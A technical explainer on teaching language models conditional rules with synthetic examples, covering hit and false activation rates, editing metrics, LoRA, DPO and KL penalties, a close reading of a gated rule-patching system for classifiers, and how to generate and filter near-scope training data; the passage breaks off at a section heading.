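# Teaching a language model a conditional rule from synthetic examples, and testing when it applies

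## What a conditional edit is and how it can fail

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each one using the probabilities it computes for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the model on large amounts of text. After training, developers often want to change one thing the model does and leave the rest alone. They can make this deliberate change, called an edit, with new weights, a component added beside the model, or a rule written into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.

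An edit is conditional when it should apply to some inputs and not to others. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) wrote short corrections to a text classifier in the form "if condition, then consequence". The condition is what must be true of an input for the edit to apply, and the consequence is what the model should then do. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) say in *Test, then Route* that prompts in deployed products contain many rules of this form, such as safety rules and rules for choosing a software tool.

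### One rule and three kinds of input

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant and wants to teach it the rule "If a customer reports a damaged item, ask for a photo." The condition is that the customer reports a damaged item, and the consequence is that the assistant asks for a photo. Five example messages show what makes this difficult.

| Customer's message | Kind of input | Correct behaviour |
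| --- | --- | --- |
| "My teapot arrived damaged." | in-scope | ask for a photo |
| "The mug I ordered came in three pieces." | in-scope | ask for a photo |
| "What is your policy on damaged items?" | near-scope | answer as before the edit |
| "The box was damaged, but the lamp inside is fine." | near-scope | answer as before the edit |
| "Do you deliver to Norway?" | out-of-scope | answer as before the edit |

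An in-scope input meets the condition. A near-scope input resembles an in-scope one in wording or topic but does not meet the condition, and an out-of-scope input is unrelated to the edit. The term "near-scope" comes from *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), which taught models to follow single sentences of user feedback. One rule was to answer specific Python questions with only code. "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in scope for that rule. "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" is near-scope because it mentions Python but does not ask for code.

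*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) divides inputs in nearly the same way and calls the near misses "hard out-of-scope" inputs. It also identifies hard in-scope inputs, which take some reasoning to recognize as meeting the condition. In the shop example, one might be "The teapot now pours from two places", which describes damage without using any word for it.

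The message about the box is a deliberately awkward case because the rule's wording does not settle whether packaging counts as part of the item. No training method will settle that either. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous. The shop has to decide, preferably before anyone generates a training example, because otherwise the choice of examples will determine the answer.

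### Two failures and two rates

The edit can fail to apply when it should. For example, a customer describes a broken mug in unexpected words and the assistant never asks for a photo. The hit rate is the share of in-scope inputs on which the consequence appears, so if the assistant asks for a photo in 92 of 100 damage reports, the hit rate is 92%. The edit can also apply when it shouldn't, as when a customer only wants to read the returns policy and the assistant asks for a photo. The false activation rate is the share of near-scope or out-of-scope inputs on which the edit changes the behaviour. If 30 of 200 policy questions get a different kind of answer than they did before the edit, the rate is 15%.

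Measuring the false activation rate requires comparing the model before and after the edit. If the unedited assistant already asked for a photo in reply to some policy question, the edited one has not activated falsely by doing the same. An edited assistant that never mentions photos but has become curt with everyone has still changed a great deal. Testers therefore use an invariance test, in which they run both models on the same inputs where the condition is false. The two outputs should match, but good free-form replies rarely share every word, so testers must define what counts as a match. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) criticises the usual tests on this ground and proposes a continuous measure of how much behaviour changes.

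Either rate alone is worthless. An assistant that asks everybody for a photo has a perfect hit rate. An unedited assistant has a false activation rate of zero. These sound like debating points, but published results come close to both. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, put 3,000 invented facts into Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Before any edit, the model gave the new answers 0.87% of the time and, naturally, kept 100% of its old behaviour on unrelated prompts. After one strong fine-tuning method it gave the new answers 99.8% of the time and kept 1.8% of its old behaviour. (Three thousand edits at once is a harsh load, and one rule about photos would do much less damage.)

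Averaging the two rates into one score can hide a failed edit. Stephan and colleagues averaged adherence in scope with one minus the behaviour change out of scope. An unedited model, which has no adherence and no change, scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. One of their trained models scored 0.40, averaged over 100 pieces of feedback, which is lower than if it had not been trained. Its adherence was 0.33 where the feedback applied, and its behaviour change was 0.52 where it did not. Jeong and colleagues average four measures, and on the same Llama test the unedited model outranks four of the eight editing methods. Judging an edit therefore requires both rates separately, along with the unedited model's figures.

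Reducing one of these failures can also worsen the other. Among the existing methods that Stephan and colleagues tried, those that followed the feedback better in scope tended to change more out of scope. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026), which tests edits to models that handle images and text, reports that several methods protect unrelated behaviour but extend the edit too weakly to variants that should receive it. The shop has a further reason to be cautious about triggering the rule, because damage reports are a small part of its mail and a modest false activation rate can therefore produce more wrong photo requests than right ones.

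### The same ideas in the editing literature

Most research on editing deals with facts, such as who holds an office, and it uses three other words. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNIEDIT*, define them by comparing the original model $f$ with the edited model $f'$:

- Reliability: $f'(q_e) = o_e$. On the edited question itself, the new model gives the new answer.
- Generality, more often "generalisation": $f'(q_g) = o_g$. On related questions, such as rephrasings, the new model gives the answers that follow from the edit.
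- Locality: $f'(q_l) = f(q_l)$. On unrelated questions, the new model gives the old model's answers.

The right-hand side of the last line is the old answer, whether or not it was correct, so an edit that happened to fix an unrelated mistake would violate locality. In the review *When control meets large language models* (2026), reliability and generalisation apply to inputs within the edit's scope, and locality applies to everything outside it.

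The hit rate thus covers both reliability and generalisation. The false activation rate is only roughly 100% minus locality, because the results depend heavily on which inputs the tester picks. Reliability is the least informative of the three measures, since it tests the model on the same question the edit was trained on. In the Jeong study, the fine-tuning method with 99.8% reliability scored only 58% on rephrasings. Both scores may be too high, since the test supplied the correct preceding words of the answer at each step.

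Locality tests have a similar weakness. If the "unrelated" questions are all about Norway, an edit about damage will look contained even if it affects closer topics. Chen and colleagues note that editors tend to make models overconfident in the edited content, which causes errors on questions that overlap with it but do not depend on it. Their benchmark therefore includes some locality questions that share only the subject, the relation or the object of the edited fact. For the shop, the equivalent would be messages that contain the word "damaged" or "photo", or complain about an order, but do not report a damaged item.

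### New inputs and new edits

"Generalisation" can also refer to new edits. So far, it has meant applying one edit to new inputs, such as when the assistant has learned the damaged-item rule from some messages and then receives one about a mug in three pieces. The second meaning is whether a trained system can handle edits it has never seen. For example, if the shop adds "If a customer asks about a gift card, link to the balance page" without further training, will the assistant follow that rule too?

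Mitchell and colleagues built a system for this second purpose. They trained it on a collection of edits, and users could then store new ones in a memory. A component called a gate estimates whether a stored edit's condition holds for an input, and so whether the edit should take over from the original model. Murty and colleagues likewise trained on generated rules and supplied the real ones afterwards. More recent work of this kind often concerns guard models, which judge whether a conversation breaks a set of rules. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a guard model trained partly on synthetic data and tested on unseen rules, using a test set called DynaBench. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to apply whatever policy it receives at the time of use. It judged 89.30% of cases correctly on their own test and 71.82% on DynaBench. A drop that large is a reason to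 distrust a figure that comes only from the builders' own rules, though DynaBench may just be harder. Another line of research, which *vSFT* (2026) reviews and extends, trains a network to turn a written description of a task that was not in its training directly into a small set of weights for that task.

A rule in a prompt is also a new edit, and there is some evidence about how models process such rules. Thavarasa and Sukumar gave three small open models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", in six languages. They then copied internal activity from one run of the model into another. At a middle layer, activity from a run where the condition was false flipped the answer almost every time. Activity from a run where the condition was still true but the two answer words were swapped had almost no effect. This pattern met a strict criterion in 17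 of 18 pairings of model and language, so these models seem to compute whether the condition holds before they select the answer. The conditions in these tests were much simpler than those in rules about customer complaints, where the main difficulty is deciding whether the condition holds.

Success with new edits is weak evidence of success with new inputs, because a system might accept any rule the shop writes but apply each one too widely.

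### Ways to train an edit in

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the desired answer, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. This objective contains no term for policy questions or Norway. Jeong and colleagues point out a second gap. Training can make the desired word more probable by raising its score or by lowering the scores of all other words, and the standard objective rewards both equally. Lowering the other scores can disturb the model's preferences among words the edit wasn't meant to affect.

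A LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation) is a small set of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company of that name, gives the formula. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, $r$ (the rank) is their narrow dimension and $\alpha$ sets the scale. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 needs 131,072, or 0.8% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the old model. The company found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on the small and medium datasets typical of this work, and a server can keep many adapters for one model in memory. Removing the adapter undoes the edit. It would be wrong, though, to infer that fixed weights mean fixed behaviour. The adapter adds its term on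 every input, including the ones about Norway.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same input. For a damage report, the chosen answer might ask for a photo and the rejected one might promise a refund straight away. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. For any answer $y$, let $g(y)$ be its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference. Training then minimises

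$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big).$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training should make the model favor the chosen answer over the rejected one more than the reference does. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference, and a small one lets it drift farther from it.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so the chosen answer can become less likely while the loss improves, a weakness Lambert describes in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, suppose the log-probability of the photo request (the chosen answer) falls by 1 and that of the refund promise (the rejected answer) falls by 5. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.51, yet the photo request is now about a third as likely as before. DPO also doesn't directly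 train the model's behavior on inputs that have no pairs. The model described above that scored 0.40, lower than an untouched model, was trained with DPO on in-scope pairs alone.

The usual remedy for drift is a KL penalty, a training term that keeps the edited model's output probabilities close to the original model's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

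$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the edited and the original model give to outcome $i$. The divergence is zero when the two agree. If the original assistant asked for a photo with probability 0.1 and the edited one does so with probability 0.5, the divergence over that single choice is about 0.51. On a damage report the shop wants that movement, and on a policy question it does not, so where the penalty applies matters as much as how strong it is. Jeong and colleagues leave the desired word out of their penalty for this reason. In the Llama test their method kept 45% of old behaviour on unrelated prompts, against under 2% for the closest rivals, while success on rephrasings came out at 47%, against 56% to 58%.

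Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that several large training recipes of 2026 have dropped the KL penalty, partly because it slows learning. Those recipes aim to make a model better at long tasks with tools, for which movement away from the starting model is acceptable, whereas an edit aims to keep the model close to where it started. Lambert also cites a finding that forgetting of earlier skills tracks KL drift closely ($R^2 = 0.96$), so the divergence is worth measuring even in a run that does not penalise it.

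### Why developers turned to synthetic examples

The simplest way to implement the shop's rule is a keyword filter that asks for a photo whenever a message contains "damaged". It gets three of the five messages in the table wrong, missing the mug and asking for a photo in response to both the policy question and the box. Murty and colleagues, who called such filters brittle, had the same problem with slang, where "the tacos were the bomb" is praise and "the authorities found a bomb in the restaurant" is not.

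The older alternative is to collect real messages and have people label them. This is slow, and the result can be just as crude. If most of the collected messages containing "bomb" are compliments, the model may learn that the word itself is positive. A surface cue that the model uses in place of the real condition is called a shortcut. In one comparison, Murty and colleagues needed as many as 100 labelled examples to match a handful of written rules. Stephan and colleagues argue that preference pairs take even more work to collect, because someone has to gather them in every context where behaviour should change or stay the same. A shop that has just introduced a rule also has no record of its assistant following it.

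Synthetic examples come from templates or a language model instead of users, which avoids the wait. They also let the developer request inputs that are rare in ordinary mail, above all near-scope ones. *BARRED* (2026) generates training data for guard models from a task description and a few unlabelled examples. Small models (3 billion weights) fine-tuned on that data matched or beat much larger ones on four tasks. The result carries over only partly, because guard models judge whether a rule was broken, which is easier to check than a change in an assistant's behaviour. Synthetic data can also introduce its own shortcuts, because the templates or the habits of the generating model determine which words appear together.

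## A complete small case: correcting a sentiment classifier with written rules

Synthetic examples can teach a model the wrong cue, and Murty and colleagues designed much of their 2022 editing system around that risk. Their model, T5-large, is small and old by now, but the case is easy to follow because the classifier only labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. A tester can therefore count exactly how often a rule took effect and how often it interfered. The team also edited a second classifier, which decides from a text whether two people are married.

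### From a rule to a changed answer

Each edit is one sentence of the form "if $c$, then $q$", with a condition $c$ and a consequence $q$. An override rule gives the label directly, as in "If food is described as weird, then label is negative". A feature-based rule, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", only hints at the label, because a reviewer can love the food but dislike the visit overall.

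For a review $x$, the original classifier computes $f(x)$, its probabilities for the two labels. The gate computes $g(x,c)$, the probability that the condition is true of the review. A further component, the interpreter, reads the review together with the consequence and computes new label probabilities, $\mathcal{I}(x,q)$. Writing these three quantities as $f$, $g$ and $\mathcal{I}$ for short, the final answer is a weighted mix:

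$$\mathrm{Fix} = g\,\mathcal{I} + (1-g)\,f.$$

The interpreter determines the answer when the gate value is near 1, and the original classifier does when the value is near 0. Override rules need no interpreter, since $\mathcal{I}$ puts all the probability on the stated label.

The table below applies the "bomb" rule to two sentences. The numbers are made up, and each label probability is the probability of "positive".

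| | "The tacos were the bomb" | "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier, $f$ | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gate, $g$ | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Interpreter, $\mathcal{I}$ | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mix | 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885 | 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.135 |
| Label | positive (was negative) | negative (unchanged) |

The interpreter's answer for the second sentence is badly wrong, but the low gate value makes the mistake harmless. With a gate value of 0.60, the mix would be 0.52, and the sentence about the bomb scare would be labeled positive. The gate value needed to flip the label depends on the original classifier's output. If $f$ had been 0.45 instead of 0.10, a gate value of 0.15 would have been enough. False activations should therefore be most common on reviews that were already hard for the original classifier.

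Developers can store many rules in a library. The gate scores every rule's condition against the review, and the system applies only the rule with the highest score. Adding a rule requires no training, and deleting it undoes the edit.

This system was designed to test the condition separately from choosing the answer. Thavarasa and Sukumar found only partial separation inside their three open models. Testing the condition was a distinct step, but the internal direction that switched one pair of answer words did not switch a new pair.

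### Training on template sentences

The researchers first trained T5-large on ordinary labelled data. For sentiment, they used SST2, a public set of sentences from film reviews. They then wrote templates for rules that users might write and for matching reviews, and filled the gaps from short word lists. One review template is "The [aspect] at the restaurant was (modifier) (not) [adj]", where the words in round brackets are optional. The aspect is food, service or ambience, the modifier is one of three words such as "really", or is left out, and the adjective is one of six positive, six negative and six invented words. This template yields at most 3 × 4 × 2 × 18 = 432 sentences. The marriage templates are similarly simple, with four first names and four relations, each in three or four phrasings such as "has a kid with".

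A program then checks which rules apply to each sentence. The same sentence can have different labels under different rules. For example, "The food was good, but the service was really bad" is positive under "If food is good, then label is positive" and negative under "If review contains words like really bad, then label is negative". A model that has learned one fixed label for the sentence will get one of these wrong.

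The interpreter learns by supervised fine-tuning, with the review and the consequence together as its input. The gate learns from contrasts. For each review $x$ with a true condition $c$, training also draws a random set of conditions that are false for $x$, and maximises

$$\log g(x,c) - \sum_{c'} \log g(x,c'),$$

where $c'$ runs over the false conditions. This raises the gate's score for the true condition and lowers it for the others.

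The second stage used batches of 32 and a learning rate that rose to 0.0001 over the first 100 steps. The team used performance on held-out template data to decide when to stop training early. They kept training on the original task at the same time to limit forgetting, and trained separate models for override and feature-based rules. Murty's *LanguagePatching* provides the code and the synthetic data files. Anyone repeating the work can check the code for the gate's initial weights, which Murty and colleagues describe as random in one passage and as T5's pretrained weights in another.

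### Making the model use both the rule and the review

A model trained on template data can easily learn to give the right label without using the rule. Suppose a training example pairs "The food was yummy" with the rule "If food is described as yummy, then food is good". The model can learn from the labels alone that "yummy" is praise. It may then also ignore later rules about words it has misunderstood, which are the only rules a developer would need to write.

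The remedy was to replace the informative word with an invented one, such as "wug", and to change its meaning from example to example, so that only the rule gave the meaning. In one example, the rule was that food described as wug is good, and in another, that it is bad. For the marriage task, "Alice has a kid with John" became "Alice has a wug with John", with the rule that two people who have a wug together have kids.

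Murty and colleagues call these changes entropy increasing transformations and credit the idea to Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*. That earlier work dealt with systems that should learn a new task from a few examples but can instead memorise the training tasks and ignore the examples. Its solution was to scramble the labels with a random key that the system could recover only from the examples. If $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, $X$ is the input, $Y$ the original label, $Y'$ the scrambled label and $\epsilon$ the key, then for a reversible scrambling

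$$H(Y' \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) + H(\epsilon).$$

The input alone now leaves $H(\epsilon)$ more bits of uncertainty than before, and the system has to get that information from the examples. In a test with five classes of image, Rajendran and colleagues measured 30% accuracy on new tasks when the classes kept the same numbers throughout training, and 43% when training shuffled them. The invented words have the same effect, but they change the input instead of the label. If a coin toss decides whether "wug" means good or bad, the sentence "The food was wug" leaves one bit of uncertainty about the sentiment, and a model that ignores the rule will be right half the time.

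Invented words do not prevent a second shortcut. If every example with the hint "food is good" has a positive label, the model can answer "positive" from the hint alone and ignore the review. The team therefore made the label statistically independent of the hint. In the style of their templates, "The food was wug" would be positive under that hint, and "The service was really awful, even though the food was wug" would be negative. With equal numbers of each, the model has to read both the hint and the review.

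The same check applies to the shop's photo rule from the previous section. If every training example that includes the rule also ends in a request for a photo, the assistant can learn to ask for one whenever it sees the rule, whatever the customer wrote.

### Controlled tests

The first tests also used templates, following CheckList, a method from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020). CheckList tests a model as one would test ordinary software, with many small tests that each target one ability. A template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" produces hundreds of sentences with known answers. One commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of a set of negation tests. CheckList also includes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant in the input, such as a place name, and check that the output stays the same. Murty and colleagues instead kept the input fixed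 and added a rule whose condition was false.

One in-scope test sentence for the rule about weird food was "The pizza at the restaurant was weird". The invariance tests used near-scope sentences such as "The waiter was weird" and "The tacos were not weird", which also tests negation. The comparison included two simpler methods, a text-matching pattern and a prompt with the rule pasted in front of the review.

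| Method | Sentiment, override rules: correct when the rule applies | Sentiment, override rules: unchanged when it does not | Marriage, hints: correct when the hint matters | Marriage, hints: unchanged when it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 50.0% | – | 14.5% | – |
| Synthetic training, no rules | 50.0% | – | 35.8% | – |
| Text-matching pattern | 50.0% | 100.0% | 45.8% | 88.1% |
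| Rule in the prompt | 68.7% | 63.8% | 13.9% | 87.6% |
| Gate and interpreter | 100.0% | 100.0% | 47.2% | 92.6% |

On sentiment, the gated system made no errors in either direction, and it scored 100% on both measures for feature-based rules too. Prompting scored 68.7%, but the original model already got half the labels right without a rule, so the prompt gained under 19 points. It also changed the prediction on 36.2% of the inputs where it should have done nothing. These results are weak evidence about prompting today, because the prompted model was a T5 fine-tuned for classification and had not been trained to follow instructions, although the team reported similar trouble in informal trials with GPT-3.

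The perfect scores also rest on limited evidence. The word "pizza" appears nowhere in the published template lists, so the system connected a rule about food to a new kind of food, presumably with knowledge from T5's original training. But "The pizza at the restaurant was weird" has exactly the same structure as a training template. The invariance tests also compared only labels, so a shift in probability from 0.10 to 0.135, like the one in the worked example, counts as no change.

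The marriage results are much weaker. Accuracy rose 32.7 points, from 14.5% to 47.2%, but 21.3 of those points came from the synthetic training, before anyone supplied a rule. A plain text-matching pattern came within 1.4 points of the full system, though it changed more answers that it should have left alone.

To measure what the invented words contributed, the team trained the feature-based system again without them. Average accuracy over seven rules fell from 70.6% to 55.6%. The full system's accuracy in this ablation does not fit the main results, although the team says the test sentences were the same. In the main comparison, the full system scored 100% on sentiment hints and 47.2% on marriage hints. In the ablation, it averaged 70.5% on the four sentiment rules and 70.7% on the three marriage rules. The team does not explain the difference. Perhaps the ablation scored the interpreter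 without the gate, but mixing in the original classifier, which was right 59.1% of the time, could hardly have raised sentiment accuracy from 70.5% to 100%.

The rows for "service is good" and "service is bad" also match each other exactly, both with and without the invented words, which looks like a copying error. The instructions that Murty published with the code explain how to reproduce the main tables but not this one. All seven rules did better with invented words, by between 0.8 and 32.2 points, so the direction of the effect is believable, but the 15-point average is unreliable. There is no similar ablation for the independence of consequence and label, so its separate contribution is unknown.

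### Real reviews

The next tests used reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses. The researchers labelled several hundred by hand with the writer's opinion of the food and the service, then applied rules such as "If food is good, then label is positive". The original model's label already matched the rule in 91.5% of cases, because people who like the food usually like the service too. Applying the rules raised this to 95.8%.

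Reviews in which the two opinions differ are more informative. If the food was good and the service bad, the food rule requires a positive label and the service rule a negative one. A classifier that gives each review a single label can satisfy only one of them, so an unedited model should score about 50%. The original scored 52.1%, and the model with synthetic training but no rules scored 53.5%. With the rules, the model scored 79.6%, and its predictions stayed the same on 99.4% of inputs where the condition was false. Compared with the template tests, the hit rate fell by about 20 points while the false activation rate stayed under 1%, so this system's difficulty with real sentences was in recognising or applying the rule when the condition was true.

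Other rules targeted weak spots the team found by reading 10 to 20 errors made by the model that had synthetic training but no rules. One set of reviews contained slang such as "bomb", "dope" and "the shit". To check for shortcuts, the team made a control set with the same words in their traditional sense, as in "The manager was a dope".

| Method | Slang reviews | Control set |
| --- | --- | --- |
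| Original model | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| Synthetic training, no rules | 88.6% | 100.0% |
| Text-matching pattern | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| Rule in the prompt | 85.2% | 70.1% |
| Gate and interpreter | 93.2% | 100.0% |

Without the control set, the text-matching pattern would seem to work almost as well as the full system, with less effort. The control set has only 67 sentences, of which the pattern got 8 wrong and the prompt 20. Zero errors in 67 is a good result, but would not be surprising even if the true error rate were around 4%. The rules were also less abstract than the system allows. The researchers wrote separate rules for food, service and the restaurant being described as "bomb".

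Gains elsewhere were smaller. Two rules about star ratings raised accuracy from 93.1% to 94.5% on reviews that mention stars. The text-matching version lowered accuracy to 92.7%, partly because it applied a rule to "Will deduct 1 star for the service but otherwise everything was excellent". On clothing reviews, two rules raised accuracy by half a percentage point, or about 15 more correct classifications out of 2,919 reviews.

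Murty and colleagues then tested how many real labelled examples it would take to match the rules. They fine-tuned the original model on 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 examples, with five random seeds, and stopped once it outperformed the rules. The star ratings and the marriage task each took more than 100 examples. The slang reviews took only 16, but accuracy on the control set then varied widely between seeds and dropped considerably, apparently because the model had learned to treat "bomb" as a compliment.

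This comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning. The labelled examples came from the slang reviews and so included few uses of "bomb" in its ordinary sense, whereas the gate had trained on many examples where the condition was false. A developer who added a few sentences about actual bombs might have avoided the damage. The count also leaves out the work of writing templates, though a team can reuse them for many rules.

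### Seven rules that worked better together

On 8,400 texts from a different source than its training data, the marriage classifier with synthetic training but no rules often confused having a child with someone and being someone's child. It also treated widows as never having been married. The team wrote seven override rules for these errors and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "married" predictions that are right) and recall (the share of married pairs the model finds). With all seven rules in the library, F1 was 72.9, against 65.5 for the original model, even though most of the rules did harm when used alone.

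| Condition | Label | F1 with this rule alone | Condition really true, among predictions this rule changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 2 is the son of person 1 | not married | 57.5 | 0.0% |
| Person 1 is the son of person 2 | not married | 58.9 | 75.0% |
| They have a daughter | married | 61.9 | 63.3% |
| They have a son | married | 66.8 | 78.1% |
| Person 1 is the widow of person 2 | married | 63.6 | 10.9% |
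| Person 1 is the daughter of person 2 | not married | 50.7 | 71.4% |
| Person 2 is the daughter of person 1 | not married | 49.4 | 6.3% |

The last column describes the system with all seven rules available. Murty and colleagues write that every rule lowers performance in isolation, but the rule about having a son is an exception in their table, at 66.8. Synthetic training alone had lowered F1 to 61.4, and three of the seven rules improve on that figure when used individually.

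They attribute this to the gate ranking conditions better than it estimates their probabilities. For example, the original classifier might give "married" a probability of 0.60 for the sentence "Anna and Paul have a daughter". If the library holds only the rule "If person 1 is the daughter of person 2, then label is negative", the gate might wrongly give that rule 0.70 because the rule and the sentence share the word "daughter". The probability of "married" then falls to 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. If the rule about couples who have a daughter is added, the gate might give it 0.90. The gate still gives the first rule 0.70, but only the rule with the higher score applies, so the probability rises to 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.96.

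The training objective may be part of the cause, though the team does not suggest this. With one true and one false condition, the objective depends only on the ratio of the two gate values. Values of 0.90 and 0.60 therefore give the same result as 0.30 and 0.20, although the first pair would apply a false rule and the second would barely apply a true one. The objective also does not require a gate value of 0.70 to be right 70% of the time.

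Competition between rules helps only when a better rule exists. If no condition in the library is true of an input, the rule with the highest-scoring condition still applies, in proportion to its gate value. If a shop had only one rule, about photos, no other rule could compete with it when its gate value was too high. Before using a system like this, a developer should test each rule alone as well as the whole library, and repeat the tests after removing a rule.

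More worryingly, the last column shows that across all seven rules, the chosen condition was true in only 42.9% of the cases where the system changed a prediction. Even among changes that corrected an error, it was true in only 72.3%. So more than half of the changes were false activations, though some happened to give the right label, and F1 still rose. Direction seems to have been a particular problem. The gate was right in over 70% of cases when the rule made person 1 the child, but almost never when the rule made person 2 the child. A likely reason is that the training templates for parent and child always put person 1 first.

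### Limits of the design

The system applies one rule per input and cannot combine several. Murty and colleagues give the example of a review that might need two rules from the library, "caviar is a kind of food" and a rule that overpowering caviar is spoiled. Gates in later systems can pass along every rule that matches. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) describes one such system, which fixed 68.2% of biased Wikipedia sentences, compared with 63.5% when all the rules were in the prompt.

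Computation is another constraint, because the gate runs once per rule on every input. A library of 500 rules needs 500 gate evaluations before the classifier can answer. The team suggests shortlisting rules first with a fast similarity search, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat. The search could miss a rule that applies if the input shares few words with it, as with the mug that came in three pieces.

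The templates limit which types of rule the model can learn. Rules with new words and topics worked, at least on sentiment, but the researchers expected poor results on new types of rule, such as one that requires counting. Someone has to foresee each type and write templates for it by hand. The researchers proposed that language models could generate the templates instead.

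## Generating the training examples

Developers now have a language model write whole inputs and answers instead of using templates, so the phrasing is no longer limited to what a template allows. A current model can describe a leaking teapot in the voice of a hurried, polite or furious customer. The developer still has to decide what to ask for, because a simple request for 500 damage reports will tend to produce many versions of the same few stories and no policy questions.

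### A small set for the damaged-item rule

Before generating any examples, the shop should write out the condition in enough detail to settle unclear cases. One version is "The customer says that an item in their order is damaged, and the shop has not yet dealt with it. Packaging is not an item." Without the clause about the shop dealing with it, the condition would also cover a customer who asks about something else and mentions last week's broken mug, which the shop has already dealt with.

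Combining attributes in a grid guarantees some variety in the in-scope messages. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) needed questions for training thousands of small edits, each making a model refer to one topic, such as basketball, when a secret code came first. They asked Claude for 45 categories of open-ended question, then for ten questions per category, each in a different style, such as academic, corporate, Gen Z casual or typo-filled. They trained on the 270 questions in six of the styles. The shop could cross 15 products with 5 kinds of damage and 4 styles to get 300 messages, and forbid the word "damaged" in half of them.

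Goel and colleagues generated the answers by instructing another model to work the topic into every reply. They then trained on the questions and replies without that instruction. The shop can do the same by putting the photo rule in its own assistant's prompt, collecting the replies and leaving the rule out of the training data. Because the replies come from the same assistant, they should differ from its usual ones mainly in the photo request, so training on them should change little else.

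The near-scope messages need more thought. Five kinds of near miss cover much of the ground.

| Kind of near miss | Customer's message | Why the condition is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | "Nothing was damaged this time, thank you." | there is no damage |
| Hypothetical | "If the vase arrives damaged, do I get a refund?" | it has not happened |
| Quotation | "One review says 'my mug arrived damaged'. Is that common?" | the report is someone else's |
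| Shared topic | "Which lamps are least likely to get damaged in the post?" | the customer reports nothing |
| Already dealt with | "You replaced my damaged teapot on Monday. Can I change my address?" | the shop has settled it |

All five messages contain "damaged", so a model that relies on the word will get every one of them wrong. This is useful, but if all the near misses contain the word and only half the damage reports do, the model can learn the opposite shortcut, that "damaged" is a sign not to ask for a photo. The word should be about equally common in both groups.

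Next, the shop runs the unedited assistant on every near-scope and out-of-scope message and stores its replies as training targets. If the shop wrote a better reply to a policy question instead, the model would learn that change in behaviour along with the rule. The stored text is enough for supervised fine-tuning, but a KL penalty needs the original model's probabilities for each token. A developer training a LoRA adapter can get these at any time by switching the adapter off.

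### Filtering and holding out

A second model can then judge whether each message meets the written condition. A person should read the cases where its judgment disagrees with the intended label, since some will be bad examples and others will expose a gap in the condition. Someone should also check that every in-scope reply asks for a photo. Any near-scope reply that asks for one is worth reading, because it may show that the original assistant already tended to ask for photos.

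Near-duplicates are the other thing to remove. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a simple filter for generated documents. It splits each document into its overlapping five-word sequences and compares the resulting sets $A$ and $B$ by their Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

and it drops a document that scores 0.5 or more against one already kept. Take "My teapot arrived damaged this morning and I need help" and the same sentence with "kettle". Each has six sequences and they share four, so the similarity is 4/8 = 0.5 and the second sentence goes. Customer messages are often shorter than this. "My teapot arrived damaged" has no five-word sequence at all, so the shop would need to compare shorter ones.

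The test set should include whole categories that are absent from training. A random split would put nearly identical messages in both sets, such as one about a cracked mug and one about a cracked cup. The shop might instead hold back one of the four styles, one kind of near miss, such as quotation, and all messages about furniture. Goel and colleagues tried to discover each model's hidden topic without the secret code. Twenty held-out questions, from the training categories but in new styles, revealed the topic more often than questions that an AI agent made up, even though the agent could also query the original model. They attribute this to the agent's questions being less like the training ones. If so, a false activation rate depends on how closely the test inputs resemble the training set, and testers should report rates for both near and distant inputs.

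### Where paraphrases and unedited facts came from

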